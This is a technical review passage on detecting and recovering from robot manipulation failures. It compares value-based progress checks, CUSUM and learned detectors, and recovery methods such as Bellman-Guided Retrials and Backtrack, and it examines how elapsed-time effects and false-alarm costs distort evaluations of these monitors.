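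The method can be slow to raise an alarm when applied to steps-to-go values. Cao and colleagues keep the capital nonnegative by allowing for the largest possible fall in the certificate. For a robot 60 steps from success, the largest fall is a sudden jump to success, which limits the stake to 1/59. A stalled robot has an error of 1 per step, so the capital would take 179 steps to reach the alarm threshold of 20, or nine seconds at 20 steps per second. If the designer can rule out jumps of more than 11 steps, the stake can be 0.1 and the alarm comes after 32 steps. The k-step check in the earlier 150-step example needed about 17 steps.

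The test also depends on the value function being right. For the policy that takes 125 steps instead of the demonstrators' 100, each healthy step has an average error of 0.2. At a stake of 0.1, the expected capital grows by 2% per step and reaches 11.9 after 125 steps, which raises the bound on false alarms from 5% to 59%. Subtracting 0.2 from every error would restore the 5% bound, but only if the average error never exceeds 0.2 at any healthy step.

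Han and Qu (2026) show in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* that a test can raise far more false alarms than its nominal rate when its assumption is false. They used a martingale test to decide when to adjust a program that corrects time-series forecasts. The test assumes that the order of the scores carries no information, which is different from assuming zero drift. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it fired in all 135 runs on real, uncontaminated data, although those runs could contain natural changes. On artificial scores that met the assumption, it fired in at most 1 of 60 runs. When the full system ran on synthetic data with no drift, the test fired in all 60 runs because the system's own adjustments affected the scores. The streams were far longer than a robot rollout, but a robot that retries after every alarm has a similar feedback loop.

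*E-valuator* (2025) relies less on theory about the score. It tests whether a verifier's scores for an AI agent look more like those from successful or unsuccessful attempts, and it controls the false-alarm rate even though it must estimate both distributions. Value estimates could serve as the scores, but the method needs labeled failures. When only successes are available, a designer can compute the gambler's capital and use the conformal procedure to set a threshold from its peak in each rollout. The alarm then responds to a persistent slowdown even if the value function is imperfect.

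### Rules for daily use

**Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms.** A single bad image affects the newest estimate in only one check, so two consecutive alarms are enough to filter it out. Two alarms protect much less against a slow stretch, because neighboring 20-step windows share 19 steps. Each extra alarm adds one step of delay if the monitor checks every image, but 0.8 seconds if it checks only between Du and colleagues' action chunks. The calibration should include this rule. For three alarms in a row, the score at each step is the smallest of the last three errors, and step 4 of the procedure records the largest such score in the rollout.

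A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is an alternative that accumulates evidence:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + eₜ − d)

The allowance d is the slowdown per step that the designer tolerates. The result equals the largest value of the k-step Bellman error minus kd over all look-back lengths k, so the designer does not have to choose k. With d = 0.3 and a threshold of 17, a complete stall triggers an alarm after 25 steps, while the result for a healthy policy with an average error of 0.2 tends to stay near zero. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) also uses a CUSUM to detect VLA failures, but applies it to a different score, with a reference mean and standard deviation from 50 successful episodes.

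After a recovery, the program should clear the window of saved value estimates and reset any alarm count, cumulative sum or betting capital. Each new attempt then brings another chance of a false alarm. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing a total allowed error rate among episodes, and the same method works for attempts. For example, rates of 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, halving with each attempt, add up to less than 5%. The first two rates require at least 39 and 79 successful calibration runs, respectively.

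**The threshold needs recalibration after any policy update.** A slower policy will cause false alarms at the old threshold, and a faster one may leave the threshold needlessly high. Changing the value function, camera position, control rate or look-back also requires new calibration rollouts. The monitor must not interrupt the robot during these rollouts. Otherwise it removes the good rollouts with the largest errors, which lowers the next threshold and makes the monitor more sensitive with each round of calibration.

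Between updates, an occasional batch of uninterrupted rollouts can reveal a change in conditions. If the threshold is the largest error from 20 successful rollouts and conditions have not changed, four or more of 20 new successes would trigger alarms only about 5% of the time.

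## Recovering and retrying after an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the robot is often in a state its policy can't handle, such as hovering over a dropped object with its gripper closed. Continuing from there rarely works, so the robot first has to return to a more familiar state. It may also have to act differently on the next attempt, or it could repeat its mistake. Bellman-Guided Retrials does both, while Backtrack, a method for VLAs from October 2026, only returns the arm and leaves the policy unchanged.

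### Withdrawing and steering away

When the k-step check fires, Du and colleagues withdraw the arm to a neutral position. For grasping, this can mean just lifting it away from the object. The object stays where the failed attempt left it, but a wrist camera can usually see it again. Withdrawing may also help by changing the arm's position, which can mislead the policy. *FoRe* (2026), which presents a recovery framework for VLAs, describes policies that rely too heavily on the arm's position readings. After a failed grasp, such a policy may start the transport stage with nothing in the gripper.

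The program then stores the gripper's position and orientation from the failed attempt. Du and colleagues describe this as the state that triggered the alarm, but their printed algorithm stores the state from before the last action chunk. With 16-step chunks, these states can be 0.8 seconds apart. If the empty gripper has already started to rise, the earlier position is probably closer to the bad grasp.

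On the next attempt, the policy proposes several chunks. For each one, the program finds the closest approach to any stored position, and the robot runs the chunk that keeps the greatest distance:

a* = arg maxᵢ minₜ,ⱼ ‖pⱼ − aᵢ,ₜ‖²

Here pⱼ is the j-th stored position and aᵢ,ₜ is the target position at step t of candidate i. This comparison works directly because Du and colleagues' policy outputs absolute positions. Many VLAs instead output changes in position, which a program would have to add up first.

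For example, suppose that the gripper failed on a slippery handle at (30, 10), in centimeters on the table, and the policy now proposes two chunks, shortened here to three positions each:

| Candidate | Planned positions | Squared distances from (30, 10) | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, toward the same handle | (10, 10), (20, 10), (29, 10) | 400, 100, 1 | 1 |
| B, toward another handle | (10, 10), (15, 18), (20, 25) | 400, 289, 325 | 289 |

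The robot runs B. If B fails too, with the gripper at (20, 25), the program stores that position as well. B's smallest distance is now 0 and A's is still 1, so with only these two candidates the robot would go back to the slippery handle. It needs a third candidate to try something new.

The rule requires no training and works after a single failure, but it can only choose among the policy's own proposals. If the policy aims for a different handle with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent candidates does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10%, that is 65% with the 10 candidates used in simulation and 27% with the 3 used on the real arm to save time. The robot draws new candidates for every chunk, so it may get further chances before it commits to a grasp.

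Drawing more candidates also has a cost. The formula considers only distance, so a chunk that wanders off or barely moves can win.

*CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule for retries. It reverses the arm's recorded motion to the start of a subtask, such as the grasp, samples several chunks, and runs the one with the smallest average distance to the others. The reasoning is that a policy trained on successful demonstrations produces similar actions when it is likely to succeed. If the arm has failed at the left handle, and eight of ten new chunks aim for the left handle and two for the right, this rule picks the left handle, while Bellman-Guided Retrials would pick the right.

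The better rule depends on why the first attempt failed. The robot should probably repeat a good grasp that slipped by bad luck, but it should avoid a slippery handle. In the earlier example, the probability of a slippery handle was 50% after one slip and 90% after two, so a designer might let the robot repeat the grasp once before avoiding the handle.

### The trials from 2024

Du and colleagues tested the complete system in four settings:

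| Setting | Change from training | Demonstrations | Trials per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shower caddy | An invisible barrier blocks two of the places to grasp | 500 | 100 for each of three training seeds |
| Simulated lifting | Ten held-out objects, and a separate adversarial set | 3,600 | 100 for each of three training seeds |
| Real lifting | Held-out toy kitchen objects, and three difficult objects with slippery plastic film | About 600 | 20 |
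| Real tool-cabinet door | None | Not reported | 20 |

Both lifting settings also included objects from training. For the simulated adversarial set, the researchers searched for new objects on which the base policy did worst, which left the most room for improvement. In the real adversarial test, the film also covered the gripper.

In simulation, every method received the same objects in the same starting orientations. On the real arm, the researchers matched the objects and their placement as closely as they could. Differences between methods are therefore unlikely to come from easier starting positions. The time limit was 600 steps for the caddy and 400 for simulated lifting, with at most 20 recoveries per trial. Nearly all lifting trials used fewer than four recoveries.

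The full method raised the average success rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and by about 50 points in real lifting. The lifting result comes from 60 trials per method across the three sets of objects. With success rates of, say, 35% and 85%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 15 points, so chance can't explain the gain. On the cabinet door, the success rate more than doubled.

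Steering produced an especially large gain with the caddy. Without it, the robot often got stuck, trying blocked parts again and again. With steering, its successive grasps were farther apart and often on different handles. Du and colleagues call this setting somewhat contrived, and it suits their method unusually well. The demonstrators had grasped parts picked by a random number generator, so the policy had learned many alternatives. The barrier also never moved, so a stored position remained a reliable warning.

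For simulated lifting, the researchers also report the average number of steps to success:

| Objects | Base policy | Timed resets | Without steering | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 171 | 184 | 160 | 136 |
| Held-out | 198 | 202 | 172 | 172 |
| Adversarial | 246 | 232 | 192 | 177 |
| Average | 205 | 206 | 174 | 162 |

The timed-reset baseline withdraws the arm at regular intervals, based on the average length of an expert demonstration plus a margin, and then retries without steering. Bellman-Guided Retrials without steering has the same withdrawal and policy, but uses the value function to choose when to withdraw. This reduced the average from 206 steps to 174. Adding steering saved another 12 steps, so most of the improvement over timed resets came from better timing of the withdrawals.

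Retrying on a schedule gave no benefit on average. It helped with the adversarial objects, but with the training objects it probably interrupted attempts that were going well. Retrying based on the progress check worked better, but Du and colleagues tested only one lightly tuned retry interval per setting and did not compare the check with another failure detector. They also used a fixed time limit, so detecting failures early left time for more attempts.

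Failed trials count as 400 steps, so the averages depend on both speed and reliability. If every success took 120 steps, raising the success rate from 70% to 85% would lower the average from 204 to 162, even though no successful attempt was faster. Recovery time also didn't count toward the time limit. If the averages exclude it too, a robot that withdraws once per trial would have to do so within 43 steps, or about two seconds, to finish sooner than the base policy.

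Steering saved 24 steps on the training objects, 15 on the adversarial objects and none on the held-out objects. Du and colleagues say its effect on success rates is clearest in the harder settings, but the step counts don't follow that pattern.

The trials also did not measure the alarm's precision, recall or false-alarm rate. Most recoveries began before an expert would have finished grasping and lifting the object. This timing could reflect fast detection, as Du and colleagues believe, or a monitor that interrupts good attempts early. They did see the robot abandon bad grasps before trying to lift. The improvement on training objects suggests that the useful retries outweighed any false alarms.

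The evidence from the cabinet door is the least complete because the researchers lost the setup after testing only the base policy and the full method. The completed trials don't rule out that pulling the arm back at regular intervals would also have freed a robot stuck at the handle's pivot.

### When steering away doesn't help

A later retest found almost no benefit from steering. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, gave a robot up to five attempts at each of nine simulated tasks without resetting the scene. They compared plain retrying with an adapted version of Bellman-Guided Retrials and with their own method, Failure-Aware Retry (FAR). The table gives average success rates over three seeds, with 50 trials per task:

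| Tasks | Single attempt | Plain retrying | Adapted Bellman-Guided Retrials | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six from ManiSkill and RoboSuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| Three from RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 70.9% |

FAR relies on task feedback and time limits to detect failures, so this comparison appears to test the steering rather than the k-step check. Plain retrying also did better here than Du and colleagues' timed resets did in 2024. One likely reason is that each retry got extra time, whereas the resets had to share a single step limit.

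**The objects can move.** In one example from Hao and colleagues, the gripper pushes a can away while trying to grasp it. The stored position then marks where the can used to be, and avoiding it may no longer help. Du and colleagues acknowledge that gripper positions are a poor guide in very dynamic scenes. A program that tracked the object could store the failed grasp relative to the object, but it would need a reliable estimate of the object's position.

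**There may be no safe way back.** Lifting the arm is usually safe above an open table but could cause a collision inside a cabinet. The method assumes the designer can supply a robust recovery behavior. In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) move a two-armed robot directly back to an earlier pose, which is safe in their tasks because nothing is in the way. For cluttered scenes, they suggest replaying the recent motion in reverse or using a motion planner.

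**The policy may have no alternative.** If all the demonstrations show the same grasp, every candidate will probably aim for it, and Du and colleagues say their method adds no new strategies. Steering can also do harm when only one target is correct. After a peg jams at the edge of its hole, for example, the rule favors the motion that stays farthest from the hole.

Hao and colleagues try to overcome this third limit in two ways. After a failed attempt, FAR finds the chunks with the largest drops in value and updates the policy to make them less likely than higher-valued alternatives. The update takes 1.5 to 3 seconds. FAR also adds small random changes to the actions on each retry. Across six task settings, plain retrying succeeded 68.3% of the time. The random changes alone raised this to 72.0%, the policy update alone to 72.8%, and the two together to 74.9%. The results varied by several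 points between seeds, so the test doesn't show which helps more.

FAR normally examines the values only after an attempt has ended. A version that used them to detect failures during the attempt reached only 56.2%, well below plain retrying. It could repeatedly send the robot back to earlier states, so the task was never finished. This trigger was simpler than a calibrated k-step check, but the result shows that stopping early can be worse than letting a doubtful attempt continue.

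### Backtrack: retracing the arm's path

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) recovers by moving the arm backward along the path it has just taken. The VLA continues from there with its network and sampling unchanged.

The detector is a small network that uses the VLA's internal features to output a probability that the current rollout will fail. It adds less than 1% to the VLA's parameter count. Landeg and Tambe trained one detector for each of three VLAs, using about 8,000 to 20,000 rollouts per policy. They labeled each frame with the outcome of its whole rollout, so nobody had to annotate when a mistake happened. Training sampled failures and successes equally, but the best policy, π0.5, failed in only 4.8% of its rollouts, so the output is not a true probability of failure for that policy and the alarm thresholds have to be high.

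For π0.5, the researchers tested the detector on 2,772 recorded rollouts that were not in its training data, of which 135 failed. Its AUROC for whole rollouts was 0.977. The choice of threshold involved a clear trade-off:

| Threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 2.0% | About 67% |
| 0.90 | 96% | 6.1% | About 45% |

The last column follows from the number of failures and successes in the test. Because failures are so rare, even a 6.1% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

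These rates come from a sample of frames from each rollout. In use, the detector runs once per action chunk, so it has more chances to raise an alarm. Over 10,000 rollouts of π0.5 with Backtrack, only one failed without an alarm. The detector evidently caught more than 80% of failures there, and its false-alarm rate was probably higher too.

The results for another VLA, π0-FAST, allow a minimum estimate of how often alarms interrupt rollouts that would have succeeded. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, alarms occurred in 33.7% of its rollouts, but only 14.7% of rollouts failed without Backtrack. Even if all of those failures had set off alarms, the other alarms would have interrupted about 22% of the rollouts that would have succeeded. Backtrack still raised the success rate by 7.1 points, so most of the rollouts it interrupted needlessly must have succeeded anyway.

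After an alarm, the controller works as follows:

1. It pauses the policy and replays the recorded arm motion in reverse.
2. It stops after a fixed number of steps or, in the adaptive version, once the predicted probability of failure has fallen far enough. Adaptive retreats also have a minimum and a maximum length.
3. It hands control back to the policy and ignores further alarms for 50 steps.
4. It allows at most three retreats per rollout.

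The controller records how far the arm moved rather than what the policy commanded. If the policy commands the arm to move down 3 cm but the table stops it after 1 cm, reversing the command would raise the arm 2 cm too high. The controller also reverses the gripper's actions, so retreating past a grasp opens the gripper. After a false alarm, the robot may therefore put down an object it was carrying correctly and have to pick it up again.

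Landeg and Tambe ran 2,500 rollouts per policy on LIBERO-Long, both with and without Backtrack. The retreats used up part of the same step limit:

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Gain in points | 95% interval | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 7.4 | 4.5 to 10.3 | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 7.1 | 5.9 to 8.3 | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 1.6 | 0.1 to 3.1 | 30% |

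The step limit was twice the usual one both with and without Backtrack, so extra time doesn't explain these gains. Doubling the limit raised the success rate of the unassisted policies by only 2.3 to 3.7 points. The researchers chose the controller settings on three of the five seeds. On the other two, the gains were 7.2 points for SmolVLA and 7.4 for π0-FAST, but only 0.7 for π0.5.

The effect was smaller on shorter tasks, where the policies already did well. Across all four LIBERO suites, success rates rose by an average of 3.4 points for SmolVLA, 1.7 for π0-FAST and 0.8 for π0.5. The success rate fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three of the nine combinations of policy and shorter suite.

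The settings matter most when failures are rare. For π0.5, a threshold of 0.90 with adaptive retreats of 50 to 150 steps lowered the success rate by 1.9 points (interval 0.7 to 3.1). Landeg and Tambe suggest that the frequent long retreats used up too much of the time limit. Fixed 50-step retreats at the same threshold raised the success rate by 0.8 points. By contrast, all twelve settings tested with SmolVLA on MetaWorld, a second simulated benchmark, improved on the unassisted policy, by 2.4 to 5.2 points.

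In a separate MetaWorld test, the researchers used the simulator to instantly return the arm to its earlier state. This raised success by 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 for physically retracing the path. The difference could come from the more exact return, the time saved or both. No real robot can reset instantly, but the result suggests that a faster and more accurate retreat would help.

### Comparing the two recoveries

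| | Bellman-Guided Retrials | Backtrack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Too little progress over the last k steps | High predicted probability of failure |
| Detector's training data | Successful demonstrations | Thousands of the policy's own successes and failures |
| Return | To a neutral position | Back along the recent path |
| Next attempt | Steers away from earlier failures | Uses the policy as before |
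| Time limit | Excludes recovery | Includes recovery |
| Tests | Simulation and a real arm | Simulation only |

The gains of about 50 and 7 points are not comparable because Du and colleagues mostly tested policies in unfamiliar or deliberately difficult situations, while Landeg and Tambe started with VLAs that already succeeded in 61% to 95% of rollouts on the long tasks.

For a team that has only demonstrations, Bellman-Guided Retrials is a more practical starting point than Backtrack, which needs many rollouts with known outcomes. These are easy to collect in simulation but slow to collect on a real robot. Backtrack's retreat doesn't depend on its detector, so a k-step alarm could trigger it too. Retracing the path is attractive in a confined space because the arm has just followed that path safely, but an object that has moved since then could be in the way.

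How far back the robot arm moves after an alarm can matter more than which detector raised it. Zheng and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of six real tasks while a person disturbed the scene until part of the task failed. The robot succeeded in 18.3% of trials without recovery and in 76.7% when it returned to a recognized checkpoint, such as the moment just after a completed grasp. With a different detector and the same checkpoints, it succeeded in 67.5%. When it rewound only until the alarm signal cleared, it succeeded in 20.8%, because it stopped on the path that had led to the failure.

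Backtrack's adaptive retreats also depend on the alarm signal, but their minimum length of 25 or 50 steps prevents the arm from stopping almost immediately. A k-step monitor needs a similar safeguard because its error can drop as soon as the program clears the saved values, even if the arm has hardly moved. Checkpoints avoid this problem, but a person or a vision-language model must identify suitable moments in the demonstrations. Deng and colleagues use a memory of earlier episodes, which is another way to choose where the robot returns.

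Backtrack relies on the next attempt going differently without any steering. This can happen because the arm returns only approximately to where it was, the scene has changed, or the policy samples another action. Retrying this way may be enough if the first attempt failed through bad luck, but if a hidden obstacle blocks the policy's preferred grasp, the robot is likely to run into it again. Landeg and Tambe suggest that methods that change the robot's strategy could recover some of the remaining failures. For example, a robot could retrace its path after the first alarm and start steering away only if the same attempt fails again.

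## Testing whether the alarms are useful

Du and colleagues judged their monitor mainly by whether it helped the robot succeed more often. Researchers give most failure detectors an easier test: they run the detector on recorded rollouts and count the alarms in failures and successes. In many benchmarks, a rollout stops as soon as the task succeeds, while a failed one runs to the time limit. Failures are therefore longer, and a monitor can score well just by raising an alarm whenever a rollout runs long.

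*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models on twenty recordings of a real robot pushing a chair. The ten successes lasted 12 to 24 steps and the ten failures lasted 40 to 84. A timer that sounds an alarm at step 24, without using the cameras, catches all ten failures but interrupts two successes. GPT-4o, the best of the three models, caught nine failures and interrupted no successes.

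### What a clock can score

Li, Fan and colleagues also compared a clock with FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues built from scores for unfamiliar images and uncertain actions. For the clock, they replaced FIPER's score with the number of steps elapsed and kept its calibration and alarm rules. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Random guessing would average 0.5. Time-weighted accuracy is similar but gives less credit for late alarms.

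| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted, FIPER | Time-weighted, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

On PushT, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, every failure lasted the full 38 steps. FIPER caught 98.3% of the failures and the clock caught all of them. They differed much more on successes. The clock raised no alarm in 94.1% of them, compared with 44.1% for FIPER, because most successes ended before the clock went off. The clock's alarms are also late, so it never significantly beats FIPER on time-weighted accuracy.

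The best possible score for a clock depends only on the lengths of the rollouts. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successes that last at most τ steps, and F_F(τ) the same share for failures. A clock set to τ raises an alarm in exactly those rollouts that last longer than τ. It therefore catches 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and leaves F_S(τ) of the successes alone, so

balanced accuracy = ½ [1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)]

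The best clock uses the τ with the largest difference, D⁺, between the two shares. The ceiling is then ½(1 + D⁺). On Sorting, D⁺ is 0.517, so the ceiling is 0.76. On PushT, 99% of successes end before the time limit and no failure does, so the ceiling is 0.995.

Li, Fan and colleagues computed this ceiling for 25 released sets of rollouts, some of which may overlap. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, successes also tended to last until the time limit. A high ceiling means that a detector's high score isn't evidence that it recognizes failures, but it doesn't prove that the detector relies on elapsed time.

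*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in its own data. On a set of simulated tasks, the number of times the robot had queried its policy separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000. Four failure scores had AUROCs of 0.836 to 1.000 over whole rollouts, but only 0.444 to 0.629 over the first five queries, where none was distinguishable from chance. The five-query test had only 14 failures, so it could have missed a modest early signal.

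### Changing only the stopping rule

A controlled test confirms that the stopping rule causes the effect. Li, Fan and colleagues ran an unmodified robot policy, GR00T N1.7, for 816 new rollouts on four simulated tasks. Every rollout continued for a fixed number of steps, even if the robot succeeded earlier. The clock's balanced accuracy on these rollouts was 0.500. When the researchers cut each successful recording at the moment of success and scored the same rollouts again, the clock's balanced accuracy rose to 0.965.

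If rollouts must stop at success, it is fairer to compare them at a fixed step. The evaluator picks a step, such as a quarter of the maximum length, and drops every rollout that has already ended. The evaluator then checks whether the monitor has raised an alarm by that step in the rollouts that will fail and not in those that will succeed. The remaining rollouts have all run equally long, so a monitor that uses only elapsed time can't distinguish them and scores 0.5.

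FIPER's balanced accuracy at the quarter mark was 0.547 on Sorting, 0.601 on Stacking and 0.533 on PushT. The PushT result was not distinguishable from chance at the quarter mark or at later moments. On Sorting, the ranking of six scores (five detectors and the clock) almost completely reversed between the whole-rollout test and the quarter mark. Without the clock, the result was too uncertain to establish a reversal. Choosing a monitor by its whole-rollout score is therefore risky.

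Some detectors can still distinguish failures from successes. In the GR00T rollouts, a score measuring how much the camera image differed from those in successful runs had an AUROC of 0.731 at the quarter mark, 0.759 halfway and 0.682 at three quarters. Over the same three points, the number of successful runs still in progress fell from 226 to 81 to 42. Those still running late in the task were unusually slow, so each AUROC describes a different population of runs.

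A detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 even if the camera images add nothing to the robot's other data. In a separate test on 1,248 rollouts of two tasks, Li, Fan and colleagues added an image score to a detector that already used elapsed time, joint positions and recent actions. AUROC rose by 0.0035, well below the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain. A value function that receives only images should be compared in the same way, because a simpler detector using joint positions and actions might do as well.

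### Elapsed time in the k-step check

No published study appears to have tested the k-step check against a clock in this way. The analysis below uses the check's formula to calculate how much the score could rise from waiting.

Suppose a task should take 100 steps and the robot stalls at step 40, with 60 steps left. The value estimates are accurate and the time limit is 400 steps.

| Step | 20-step Bellman error | Error measured from the start |
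|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 400 | 20 | 360 |

With a fixed window of k steps, the error levels off at k. The error measured from the start keeps growing because it equals the steps elapsed, plus the estimated steps left, minus the original estimate of 100. The estimated steps left can't be negative, so the error at step t is at least t − 100. With a threshold of 17, the alarm must sound by step 118, even if the network wrongly predicts that success is near.

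The cumulative sum (CUSUM) has the same property. With an allowance of 0.3 per step and a threshold of 17, it must raise an alarm by step 168 in this task. This is useful on a robot because an attempt that has taken far too long has probably failed. But a simple timer provides the same protection without a value function.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, describe a monitor that measures from the start. It estimates the fraction of the task remaining from a VLA's internal activations and subtracts the fraction that should remain after t steps:

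score = estimated fraction left − (1 − t / average successful length)

In the example above, the stalled robot's score is 0 at step 40, 0.6 at step 100 and 3.6 at step 400. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.788 on simulated tasks and 0.78 on real ones. Scoring the same rollouts by elapsed time alone would show how much of the monitor's AUROC comes from elapsed time. For their simulated tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues also labeled the moment of failure by hand and scored individual time steps. This is a good way to measure detection, but it doesn't remove the effect of elapsed time, because steps after a failure also tend to come late in a rollout.

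A fixed window avoids the growing score, but longer rollouts still have more chances to raise an alarm. Suppose the value function is useless and its 20-step errors are pure noise. A 100-step success contains five separate windows and a 400-step failure contains twenty. If each window has a 2.3% chance of an alarm, the monitor interrupts 11% of successes and 37% of failures by chance. Ranking the rollouts by their largest error gives an AUROC of 0.80, because the largest of the 25 errors in a success and a failure has a 20/25 chance of coming from the failure.

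Longer failures also give a working detector more frames in which to detect the problem. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* compares simulated failures that ran to the time limit with real ones that an operator stopped early. In the simulated failures, 64% to 66% of the frames came after the failure had begun, compared with only 9% to 14%, about two seconds, in the real ones. On simulated samples as small as the real ones, the monitor had a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00. Its AUROC on the two real tasks was 0.70 and 0.60.

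Du and colleagues' trials provide some evidence that the k-step check does more than act as a timer. Their timed resets used a clock to trigger the same withdrawal, and the value-based version without steering succeeded more often than timed resets in all but one setting. The comparison is based on completed tasks, so longer recordings of failures can't inflate the result.

### What could still be saved

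An accurate alarm is useful only if the robot can do something better than carry on. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation, where a program can return to an earlier moment and try something else. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, for 1,562 rollouts and saved the complete state at every action-chunk boundary. They then started 128,340 new runs, called branches, from these states.

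Each branch either let the policy continue or first ran a fixed recovery script that paused the arm, lowered and released anything in the gripper, and then retracted the arm. Every branch had only the time left in the original attempt. The researchers started with four branches per intervention at each saved state and added more where the result was close.

The recoverability horizon is the latest saved state from which at least one available intervention has a sufficient chance of success. The main analysis sets the threshold at 50% and estimates the chance cautiously, so two successes in four branches aren't enough. With OpenVLA-OFT on a set of altered tasks, only 14 of 66 failures had such a state if the policy simply continued. Adding the recovery script as an option raised the number to 34.

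The same script didn't help in every test. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either intervention alone. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions, the script reduced recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one set, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another. So whether an alarm comes in time depends on the robot's response as well as its situation.

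When the policy simply continued, every monitor tested raised more than half of its alarms after the horizon, counting only failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. The horizon often comes early, which makes this result less bad than it sounds. An alarm at a random moment would also be late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a failing attempt early can save time even when the robot can't recover. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues consider a simple response to an alarm, in which the robot stops, someone or something resets the scene, and the robot starts again. This saves the time left in a doomed attempt if the alarm is correct, but a false alarm adds a reset and another attempt, which might fail.

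Setting the expected savings equal to the expected losses gives the false-alarm rate at which the monitor breaks even:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C)

All costs are in units of one reset. The researchers assume that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth as much as a reset. Their worksheet for one monitor, on altered tasks, gives these values:

| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
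|---|---|---|
| p, share of attempts that fail | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| d, share of failures with an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| T_f, length of a failure | 220 steps | 220 steps |
| t_d, average time of the alarm in a failure | 133.0 steps | 129.3 steps |
| c, cost of one step | 0.00103 | 0.00089 |
| Δ, reset cost minus the time saved by stopping a success | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| C, cost of completing a task with no monitor | 0.297 | 0.255 |
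| f*, break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, each correct alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.090 resets, while each false alarm adds the equivalent of 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets. There are 0.159 failures for every success, and 87.9% of these failures trigger an alarm. The monitor therefore breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241, or about 1% of successes. At its actual rate of 7.25%, it added the equivalent of 0.0835 resets per completed task, with a 95% interval of 0.0294 to 0.1392.

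An ideal detector would catch every failure at the first step, so d = 1 and t_d = 0. Even for this detector, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is only 2.0% to 3.3% across the two policies, so the 5% target common in threshold calibration would be too high. Conformal calibration would need more than 220 successful rollouts to target a false-alarm rate of 0.45%.

This monitor counted how many action chunks had passed since the gripper last moved more than 1 cm, so it would not flag a gripper wandering around a dropped object. It did not use a learned value, so its results don't measure how well a k-step Bellman check would perform. The formula applies to both because it needs only the times and rates of the alarms.

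The break-even rate also depends on the failure rate and on how much a reset counts relative to a successful attempt. If half of the OpenVLA-OFT attempts failed and the alarm times stayed the same, the break-even rate would rise from 1.0% to about 3.5%. If a reset counted only as much as two successful attempts, it would be about 4.0% at the original failure rate. The researchers also tested that lower reset value, and the monitor still lost the equivalent of 0.0551 resets per completed task.

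### High scores without a benefit

RESCUE compares five kinds of monitor across 15 combinations of monitor and test set. It judged each combination on five measures of detection or timing, and 61 of the 75 verdicts favored the monitor. These verdicts overlap, so they aren't independent tests. The researchers also checked whether stopping and resetting the robot after an alarm cost less than never intervening, and found that it did in none of the 15 combinations. A clock that stopped the robot at a fixed step also passed 14 of its 20 detection and timing checks.

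Elapsed time explains part of the disagreement. Every failure in RESCUE lasted 220 steps, and a count of action chunks had an AUROC of 1.000. The gripper-motion monitor's AUROC was 0.979 over whole rollouts but 0.637 when the researchers limited each task to an early window.

False alarms are another part of the explanation. A detector based on SAFE ranked failures well, but when its thresholds were chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate averaged 26.5% on unseen tasks. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test rollouts.

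Acting on alarms helped in some cases where the policy was weak. On a set with a 34% failure rate, the largest saving was 0.0431 resets per completed task. Replacing the full reset with the recovery script also reduced the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. The script is closer to Du and colleagues' withdrawal, which keeps the current attempt going. On the two main test sets, however, no monitor showed a clear benefit with either response. The cost model also leaves out damage, so it doesn't count the benefit of stopping a robot before it breaks something.

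Interventions can turn successes into failures. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a robot policy supervised by a separate AI model. The supervisor intervened in all 11 cases where the combined system failed a task that the policy could complete alone. In one case, after what may have been a false stall alert, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir. The supervisor rescued 20% to 56% of failures, depending on the type of failure.

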